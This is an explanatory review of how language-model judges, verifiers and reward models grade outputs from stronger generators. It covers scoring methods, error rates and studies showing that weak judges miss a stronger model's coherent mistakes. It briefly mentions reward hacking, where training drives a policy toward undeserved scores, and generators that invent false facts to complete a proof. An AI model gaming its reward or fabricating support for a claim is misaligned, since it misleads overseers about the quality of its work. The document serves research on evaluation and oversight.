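# Judging outputs from a model stronger than the judge

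## Judges, reward models and what makes a generator stronger

A large language model (LLM) writes text in reply to a prompt, such as an essay, a computer program or the solution to an equation. People were the first to judge the quality of this text, and their verdicts are still the usual standard, but human judges are slow and expensive and often disagree. Automatic metrics are much cheaper. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. But such metrics need a known good text for comparison and do poorly on open-ended writing, so developers now hand much of the grading to a second language model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this practice.

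The model that writes the responses is the *generator*, and the model that scores or compares them is the *judge*. This arrangement seems safe enough when the judge is clearly better at the task than the generator, but the judge is often worse. A developer that has just trained its best model has no better model of its own to judge it with, and a judge that grades millions of responses has to be cheap to run.

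### Forms of judging

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function of the samples to evaluate and a context, which holds the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. A *pointwise* judge evaluates one sample and usually gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. A *pairwise* judge compares two samples and picks the better one or declares a tie. A *listwise* judge ranks more than two. Many experiments on mathematics use a simpler pointwise judge, usually called a *verifier*, that answers only "correct" or "incorrect".

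Zheng, Chiang and colleagues noted in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that pairwise judging scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. A pointwise judge avoids this growth, but it can miss a small difference between two good answers, and its absolute scores may change when the judge model changes.

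In any of these forms, the prompt may include a *reference answer*, a known correct answer for the judge to compare with the response. A *reference-free* judge has to work out whether the response is right without one. This is the common situation in practice, since someone who already had the answer would seldom need the generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies reference-free verifiers, which read a problem and a proposed solution, write out their reasoning and end with a verdict.

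The damage a wrong verdict does depends on how developers use it. On a leaderboard, it contributes to ranking a model incorrectly. In filtering, a developer samples many responses and keeps those the judge accepts, or only the one with the top score, so a wrong verdict lets a bad response through to a user or into the next training set. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward, and the generator being trained is called the *policy*. A mistake can compound here because training pushes the policy toward whatever earned a high score, even if the score was undeserved. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*.

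### How a reward model learns to score

Any capable LLM can act as a judge with a suitable prompt, but a judge can also be trained for the purpose. The most common trained judge is the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is trained on comparisons in which people, or another model, choose between two responses to the same prompt. This is convenient because people find it far easier to choose between responses than to score each one consistently.

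To get from choices to numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assigns each response a score r and sets

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. A pair ranked correctly by 3 points adds about 0.05 to that sum, while a pair ranked incorrectly by 3 points adds about 3.05, so badly misordered pairs have the most influence on how the network changes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

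The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to deal with this in *Helping or Herding?* before they could average several reward models. Comparing a score of 4.2 on one prompt with a score of 3.1 on another therefore doesn't reliably show which response is better.

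The formula also does not constrain the model where the data contain no comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the fit recovers the true preference probabilities for the pairs that the data compare, provided those preferences have the Bradley–Terry form. For other pairs the network still outputs a number, but it is an extrapolation that the proof does not cover.

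An experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues shows how far such extrapolations can diverge. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in random seeds, using five pretraining runs and fine-tuning each five times. The 25 performed nearly the same on held-out data similar to the training data. On one summarization task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the reward models picked the best of sixteen sampled responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners more than half the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since several of the sixteen may be about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the winner much lower scores than models from the picker's own run did, which is harder to explain that way. The preference data didn't fully determine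 how to score responses, and reward models from different pretraining runs extrapolated from it differently.

Pukdee and colleagues also tried real preference datasets. They trained four versions of the same small scoring layer, each on 10,000 pairs from a different collection, and tested them all on responses from one of those collections, a general instruction-following set called UltraFeedback. The version trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly. Two versions trained on collections weighted toward safety questions ordered 74% and 75% correctly.

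### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of error, rejecting a correct response or accepting an incorrect one, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of incorrect responses it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of TPR and TNR, so guessing scores 50% whatever the mix of correct and incorrect responses.

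Take ten answers from a generator that is usually right: eight are correct and two are wrong. Three imaginary judges grade them.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Lenient | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 90% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Careful | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 90% | 87.5% | 100% | 94% |

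When eight of a generator's ten answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 80% without judging at all. The lenient judge accepts all eight correct answers and one of the two wrong ones, so it ties with the careful judge at 90% accuracy despite missing half of the errors. With a weaker generator that gets only four of ten answers right, the lenient judge still accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, but its accuracy drops to 70%. As a generator improves, a judge that accepts its answers without checking them therefore scores higher on accuracy without getting any better at finding errors.

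*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example of the problem. Two judges at Meta checked 1,000 responses for rule violations, which were present in 8.3% of them. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%. The second still had higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the harmless responses, which were the large majority. The first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Pairwise judging mostly avoids the problem because the better response is about equally likely to be in either position, so a judge gains nothing by always choosing the same position.

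The judge's errors also distort comparisons between generators. If a generator solves a fraction x of the problems, the judge will mark a fraction TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x) as correct. For the lenient judge, a true 80% becomes 90% and a true 40% becomes 70%, so a real lead of 40 points shrinks to 20. Collot and colleagues show that the shrinking factor is always TPR + TNR − 1, known in statistics as Youden's J. This shrinkage is tolerable because the generators stay in the same order as long as J is positive. But the calculation assumes that the judge has the same TPR and TNR on both generators, and Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch fewer of the errors that stronger generators make.

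A strong generator produces few wrong answers, and two are far too few to estimate a TNR from. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by drawing many responses to each problem and giving the judge eight of them, four correct and four incorrect wherever the generator had produced enough of each.

### Capability gap and distribution shift

When people say a new generator has "outgrown" its judge, they can mean that it is better at the task (a *capability gap*) or that its responses look unlike the ones the judge was trained on (*distribution shift*). Distribution shift does not in itself imply a difference in quality.

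A capability gap is fairly easy to measure where problems have known answers, because the generator and judge can be tested on the same problems. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to every problem from each of 15 models and calculated each model's *pass rate*, the share of its solutions that were correct. They used every model as both generator and judge, so each judge's pass rate can be compared with the generator's. For open-ended tasks without an answer key, the usual substitute is a rating based on people's head-to-head votes, such as those the Chatbot Arena website collects.

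Their experiments include cases where the judge and the generator differ almost only in capability. The smallest Qwen2.5 model they studied, with 3 billion parameters, judged mathematics solutions by the 72-billion-parameter model of the same family. Neither had been specially trained as a judge on an older set of responses, and models from the same family tend to write alike, so the small model's main handicap is that it is worse at mathematics. A multiple-choice test where the judge sees only the chosen letter would isolate capability even better, because the letter looks the same whichever model chose it.

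For shift without a gap, consider what LeVine, Pikus and colleagues did in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They took a reward model that had learned to compare English summaries and ran the same summaries through machine translation into French, Spanish and German. No generator had improved. The reward model's accuracy still fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. When they translated the source texts and left the summaries in English, accuracy only fell to 70.3%, so unfamiliar responses hurt more than unfamiliar prompts. (Clumsy translation may have blurred real differences between some summaries, in which case a little of the drop is not the reward model's fault.)

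Shift has no standard unit like the pass rate. LeVine and colleagues created shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, and increased it by raising the probability of these changes step by step. Pukdee and colleagues compute "connectivity", which measures how well the comparisons in the training data determine the scores of the test responses. It was low for the two safety-weighted collections. Higher connectivity does not always mean higher accuracy, however. A collection of Reddit comparisons had higher connectivity to the UltraFeedback test than UltraFeedback's own training data but gave lower accuracy, 78% against 82%.

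In practice, stronger generators and unfamiliar responses usually occur together. A company fine-tunes a judge on responses from this year's models and still uses it next year, on models that solve more problems and also write differently. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies this situation and also tests the reverse, with judges scoring older, weaker models. In that case the responses are unfamiliar, but the generator has no advantage. In reinforcement learning, the same process happens within a single training run. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that the policy gradually moves away from the responses in the reward model's training data, and that the scores become less trustworthy as it does. If training is working, the policy is also getting better at the task.

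Distribution shift and a judge's inability to tell which answer is right are separate problems, and fixing one may do nothing for the other. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed handling shift by widening the training data, or by detecting unfamiliar inputs and referring them to a person. Neither helps much if the labeler or the person cannot tell which of two answers is right. A judge in that position needs additional help, such as the reference answer, a tool that runs the code, or a hint about where to look.

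### Is checking easier than solving?

The main reason to expect that a weaker model can judge a stronger one is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The speaker in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* states this as a general principle for supervising AI. Factoring is the standard example. As Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. A judge with a multiplication program would catch every wrong pair, however strong the generator.

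But factoring belongs to a family of problems that computer scientists define by the existence of a quick check, so it isn't evidence that quick checks are common. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more mixed examples. A finished sudoku is trivial to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as doing the sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, since anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem.

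A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose is hard to judge because a single false step can invalidate it, and the checker has to follow every step, including those the writer skipped as obvious. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that correctness is hard to establish on these problems without expert review. The company then believed at least five of the proofs were likely correct, but one in which it had been confident turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In June, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) published referee reports on the AI solutions to a second batch of ten problems in *First Proof Second Batch*. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day over a sign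 error, as Retraction Watch reported in *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

A proof in a formal language such as Lean, however, is close to the factoring case because a program checks every step. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

### The agreement figures of 2023

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges goes back to Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers from six models to the 80 two-part questions in the MT-Bench set. GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose between pairs of these answers. GPT-4 agreed with the people on 85% of the first-part votes, and the people agreed with each other on 81%. The headline figure of "over 80%" agreement was widely repeated.

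The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people leaves out ties, so it is based on only 859 of 1,343 votes. GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie if it flipped when the two answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with people also depended heavily on which models were being compared, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

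The votes recorded which answer people preferred, and both a person and a judge can prefer a fluent wrong answer. The same paper's results on correctness were less encouraging, since GPT-4 misgraded elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. The six generators were GPT-4 itself and five weaker models, so the experiment had no generator stronger than its judge.

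## Why a stronger model's errors are harder to catch

The 2023 agreement figures don't show what happens when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another, which produced many such pairs. Fourteen of the models were openly available, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, from grade-school sums to olympiad questions, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions, and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language.

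The difficulty of the problem, the strength of the generator and the strength of the judge each affected the verdicts differently across 225 pairings of fifteen generators with fifteen judges.

### Difficulty, generator and judge

Zhou and colleagues define a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models on it. As problems get harder, judges accept fewer of the correct responses (TPR), but the share of incorrect responses they reject (TNR) shows no consistent trend. TPR probably falls because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. A 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as the judge, got 1/5 and rejected the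 response. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained this kind of solving mistake.

The generator's strength mostly affects TNR. Judges accept most correct responses from any generator, and slightly more from strong ones, but they catch far fewer of a strong generator's errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. TNR also fell as generators got stronger in the other two domains and for nearly every judge.

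Better problem solvers are also better judges on average, but how much better depends on the problem's difficulty. On medium problems, which the models solve 40–50% of the time, a judge's balanced accuracy rises almost linearly with its own pass rate. On hard problems (10–30%), it levels off at about 65% in mathematics and hardly rises in the other domains. For example, Qwen3-32B solves about 60% of the mathematics problems in the 20–30% band and Qwen2.5-72B solves about 40%, yet both judge them with a balanced accuracy of around 70%.

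Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracies in judging solutions to those problems differ by about 10 points. So a judge that can solve a problem can still miss a mistake in another model's solution.

### How a coherent mistake gets through

One of Zhou and colleagues' case studies shows how this happens. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick an odd prime (probability 25/36) or both pick 2 (probability 1/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

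Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but added the odd-sum case to its total and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, found that the response contradicted itself, worked out an answer of 13/18, and rejected the response. On the same problem, GPT-4o stated early on that both numbers must be odd, which missed the case where both are 2, and then calculated 25/36 without further error. The same judge accepted this solution and repeated the false claim in its explanation.

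Qwen2.5-72B could evidently solve the problem, since it did so while grading Llama. But an attentive reader can spot Llama's mistake just by reading the response, because two of its sentences contradict each other, whereas finding GPT-4o's mistake requires listing the cases from scratch. Every later step in GPT-4o's response follows from the false one, so a judge that only checks whether each step follows will find nothing wrong.

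To see whether this is typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong responses for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong responses contained one. This fits the explanation, but it would be weaker evidence if GPT-4.1-mini overlooks contradictions in well-written text for the same reasons the other judges do. The count also doesn't establish that the responses the judges rejected were the ones with surface errors.

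Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had found something similar at OpenAI with summaries instead of mathematics. Human labelers found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in more than 30% of the strongest model's. The stronger model may simply have written better summaries. But even among summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw, model-written critiques were less likely to be helpful when a larger model had written the summary. Larger models also wrote better critiques, and this ability grew faster with size than their summaries became harder to critique, so they got better at criticizing their own work. A judge that improves along with the generator may therefore keep up, while a fixed judge falls behind.

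### What filtering gains

A low TNR matters most in filtering. If a share p of the generator's responses is correct, the share of accepted responses that are correct, known as *precision*, is

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)).

The gain from filtering is precision minus p. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this formula in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 12 models in every combination of generator and judge. The generator produced up to ten solutions, stopping when the judge accepted one, and the calculated gains predicted the actual improvements well.

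Suppose a weak generator is right 30% of the time, and its judge has a TPR of 90% and the 68% TNR that Qwen2.5-72B had on Llama-3.1-8B. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge accepts 270 of the 300 correct ones and 224 of the 700 wrong ones. Precision is 270/494, or 55%, a gain of about 25 points. Now take a strong generator that is right 70% of the time, with a TPR of 95% and the 17% TNR from Qwen3-32B's errors. The judge accepts 665 of the 700 correct responses and 249 of the 300 wrong ones. Precision is 73%, a gain of only about 3 points. (The pass rates and TPRs here are assumptions. Only the TNRs are measured.)

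The strong generator has less room to improve because it is already right 70% of the time, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference. If the judge had kept its 68% TNR, filtering would have raised the strong generator's accuracy to 87%, a gain of 17 points.

Zhou and colleagues measured the gains from filtering with GPT-4o as the judge on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 afterwards. This was one of the more favorable cases. Over whole problem sets, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. Gains were largest for weak to middling generators, whose errors the judge could still catch and whose correct answers it mostly accepted.

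On the same 181 problems, the small Qwen3-4B had a pass rate of 93.8% alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its responses. GPT-4o scored 95.2% when it solved the problems itself, but it used 482 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with 193 for judging. For someone who can run a small model cheaply, paying for a strong judge may make more sense than paying for a strong generator.

A better judge seems less worth paying for when the generator is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges, and neither gained more than about 10 points on strong generators' responses, even at the most favorable difficulty. In the language-reasoning domain, both caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

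### Frontier mathematics, step by step

The problems above end in a short answer, so a judge can sometimes grade them without following the reasoning, but grading a proof requires following each step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) took 80 recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. Annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, spent over 500 hours grading 200 solutions. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong, including steps that relied on an earlier mistake. Then 29 judges graded the same steps, and the table gives results for nine of them.

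| Judge | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) | Flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 91% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 16% |

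All nine judges accept most of the correct steps, but they differ in how many wrong steps they reject, and the worst accept almost every step. The last column is higher because a judge rejects a solution if it rejects any step, and a flawed solution usually has several wrong steps, so the judge has several chances to reject it.

Some of the undetected mistakes resemble GPT-4o's forgotten pair of twos. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point, then treated it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized judge from ByteDance, accepted both steps.

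Pandit and colleagues also compared the three generators, using the same three models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three judges to catch, and Claude was the weakest generator, with only 4 flawless solutions out of 72. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more flawless solutions. So the stronger generator's errors were harder to catch when Claude was compared with either of the other two, but not when GPT-5 was compared with Gemini.

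In a more hopeful result from the same paper, each of the three models was right more often when grading its own steps than when writing them. This is a low bar, because a model that accepted every step would be right equally often at both. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

When gpt-oss-20B graded with little reasoning, a majority vote over as many as 16 runs on the same solution was no better than a single run. Voting removes a judge's random mistakes, so this result suggests that the judge was missing the same errors on every run. Letting it reason for longer raised its balanced F1 score (the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR) from 60 to 71.

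*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models each error as having its own probability of getting past the judge. Suppose a judge catches 17% of errors on average, and a developer discards a response if any of three runs rejects it. The three runs catch 43% of errors if every error has a 17% chance of being caught on each run, but only 17% if the judge always catches the same errors and always misses the rest. Because these probabilities depend on the errors, the paper recommends testing a judge on mistakes made by the generator it will check, rather than on planted mistakes or another model's.

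### When the weaker model is right

The effect also appears in pairwise judging. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. The revealing cases have one correct and one incorrect solution.

When only one of the two models was right, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which one. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict 94.6% of the time (1,655 samples) when Qwen2.5-14B solved a competition problem and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B did not. When Gemma was right and Llama 3.1 70B's own answer was wrong, Llama gave the right verdict 14.5% of the time (62 samples). Accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model had the correct answer, although such cases are rare.

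Stephan and colleagues suspected that judges respond partly to style. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from word choice or part-of-speech sequences. The classifiers were right about 70–75% of the time, compared with a little over half for always predicting "both correct". But strong models write differently and are also right more often, so verdicts would correlate with style even if a judge looked only at the mathematics.

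The rare cases may also be unusual in other ways. A small model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, which gives a judge that reads the reasoning some grounds for rejecting the answer.

### Other explanations for the drop

Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so their errors might be harder to catch because the problems are harder, not because the generators are stronger. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by calculating TNR only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. For each problem, they drew one wrong response per generator, and they repeated the draw eight times. The fall from 68% to 17% was therefore measured on the same problems for every generator. Even the strongest model sometimes gets these problems wrong, so the exact figures may not apply to easier ones.

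The other comparisons are less well controlled. In Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 made mistakes on nearly every problem, including the easier ones, which may be part of why its errors were easier to catch. The same paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that scores individual steps, had a score for finding the first error of 78.3 on an older benchmark but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. But the new benchmark has harder problems and stronger generators, and the reward model was trained on other responses, so the drop could come from any of these.

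Wrong answer keys are another possible cause. If the key is wrong and a strong model gives the true answer, the experiment counts the response as an error and the judge's acceptance of it as a miss. A weak model is more likely to be truly wrong on the same problem, so bad keys lower the measured TNR more for strong generators. Zhou and colleagues rechecked the mathematics answers with several programs and two LLMs, but those checks rely on the same keys. Still, for bad keys to explain the whole fall from 68% to 17%, three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct. That seems too many for a test set with so much competition mathematics, though a smaller share could explain part of the fall.

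The 17% figure also comes from one Qwen model judging another. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resemble their own, so some of the drop may be due to the two models being from the same family. That can't explain the whole drop, because TNR also fell for GPT-4o and for judges from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

### Stronger and newer judges

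Most of the judges in these experiments are now old, and many answered without the long reasoning that current models use. Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. These caught more errors on easier problems, but their TNR still fell as generators got stronger. TNR also fell for the much larger Qwen3-235B, and for Qwen2.5-72B with two other prompts, one of which had it solve the problem before judging.

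Smaller judges still have trouble, even the newer ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an attempt to build a benchmark of proofs with affordable judges, including gpt-oss-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast. These judges were either too inaccurate or clearly favored some generators. Frontier models judged well enough but cost too much, so the benchmark used problems with final answers instead. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller graders inflate scores because they miss small failures in individual claims, and it describes several wrong proofs that look like the right one.

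When both models are strong, a judge's accuracy can depend little on which of them wrote the proof. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91% of its own proofs correctly and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3. o3 judged 81% of its own proofs correctly and 92% of Gemini's. These are overall accuracies, so they could hide differences in true negative rate (TNR), but they show nothing like the collapse seen with weak judges.

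Strong judges still accept coherent nonsense under some conditions. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Some generators invented false facts to complete the proof. Human graders gave these proofs 0, but nearly every frontier judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. The prompt misled the judges by presenting the statement as true, so this failure need not involve a capability gap.

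In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro compared responses that a model had improved with user feedback against versions made without it. The judge preferred the version with feedback 80.8% of the time when the small Qwen3-8B had written both, but only 54.6% of the time, close to chance, when Gemini 3 Flash had written them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is more capable than Gemini 3 Flash, so a judge's advantage may shrink to almost nothing well before the generator overtakes it. However, feedback may also have improved the stronger model's responses less, which would make those pairs harder to tell apart.

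## What the judge has to know: its own ability, reference answers and shared mistakes

Zhou and colleagues found that better problem solvers are better judges on average, at least on problems of medium difficulty. But that average doesn't show whether a judge can grade a particular question that it would get wrong itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this on individual questions in *No Free Labels*.

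Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. One was about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the 1,200 responses, counting a response as wrong if any part was wrong. Five of the six models then served as judges, so for every question they knew whether the judge had answered it correctly itself.

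In the pairwise test, the judge saw one correct and one wrong response and had to pick the correct one. The table gives its agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. If the judge never declares a tie, a kappa of 0.30 means it picks the right response about 65% of the time, and 0.83 means about 92%.

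| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer as reference | Could answer: expert reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer as reference | Could not answer: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
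| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all five judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than guessing. GPT-4o struggled with these questions mostly because it didn't know the answer. An expert's reference brought it back up to 0.83 on them, close to its 0.92 on the questions it could answer. The reference would not have helped this much if the main problem had been that the responses were more complicated and harder to follow.

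### Right and wrong references

With an expert's reference answer, the small Qwen2.5-7B judged the same responses better than GPT-4o did without one. But a reference doesn't make every weak judge reliable, since the judge still has to compare the response with the reference correctly. Even with a reference, Yi 1.5 34B only reached 0.56 on the questions it couldn't answer itself.

A wrong reference can be worse than none. For the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the references to give a wrong answer in the same style. Kappa, pooled over the five judges, was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct responses, which no longer matched the reference. Occasionally a judge detected that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

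Wrong references also occur outside controlled experiments. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of them were wrong or had invalid reasoning. But people don't have to write every reference. When GPT-4o wrote the references and people checked them, kappa was 0.61, not far below the kappa with human-written references.

A judge can also write its own reference. In the pairwise test, this helped all five judges, but only when their own answer was right. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it used its own wrong answer. Someone who needs a judge usually can't tell whether the judge's answer is right.

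### Does a good solver make a good judge?

Two other papers seem to disagree about how closely solving and judging go together. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They built 350 pairs of one right and one wrong response, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Because GPT-4o wrote both responses in a pair, a judge can't choose between them by favouring one model's style. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25%.

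The scores are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o got 56.6%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, got 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. But Tan and colleagues also had four of the judges solve the questions themselves:

| Model | Solving | Judging | Solving, programming only | Judging, programming only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
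| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the better solvers were the better judges, and Tan and colleagues concluded that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the results varied widely by subject. All four models were better at solving the programming problems than at judging them, while the reverse was true for mathematics. There were only 42 programming pairs, but Claude's gap between solving and judging amounts to ten of them.

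Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had more trouble judging its own mistakes. Its accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8% on a second set of pairs, which Tan and colleagues built from Claude's responses. The pipeline selects questions that the generator sometimes gets wrong, so Claude's own knowledge of them was unreliable. Other judges also did worse on Claude's pairs, so part of the drop is because the pairs are harder in general.

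*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker link. Eleven judges marked individual answers from three generators as correct or incorrect, and also answered the questions themselves. At first the link looked strong. On MMLU-Pro, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B as a judge had an F1 score (which combines precision and TPR) of 89 on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the rest.

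But much of this difference comes from leniency. All 11 judges accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. A judge that accepts every answer could show a similar difference without using its knowledge. For example, it might be able to answer 60 of 100 questions, and the generator, which also finds those 60 easier, might get 54 of them right but only 16 of the other 40. The judge's verdicts would then be right on 90% of the questions it can answer and 40% of the others.

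To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly, holding fixed whether the generator's answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. When they showed each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the correlation rose above 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

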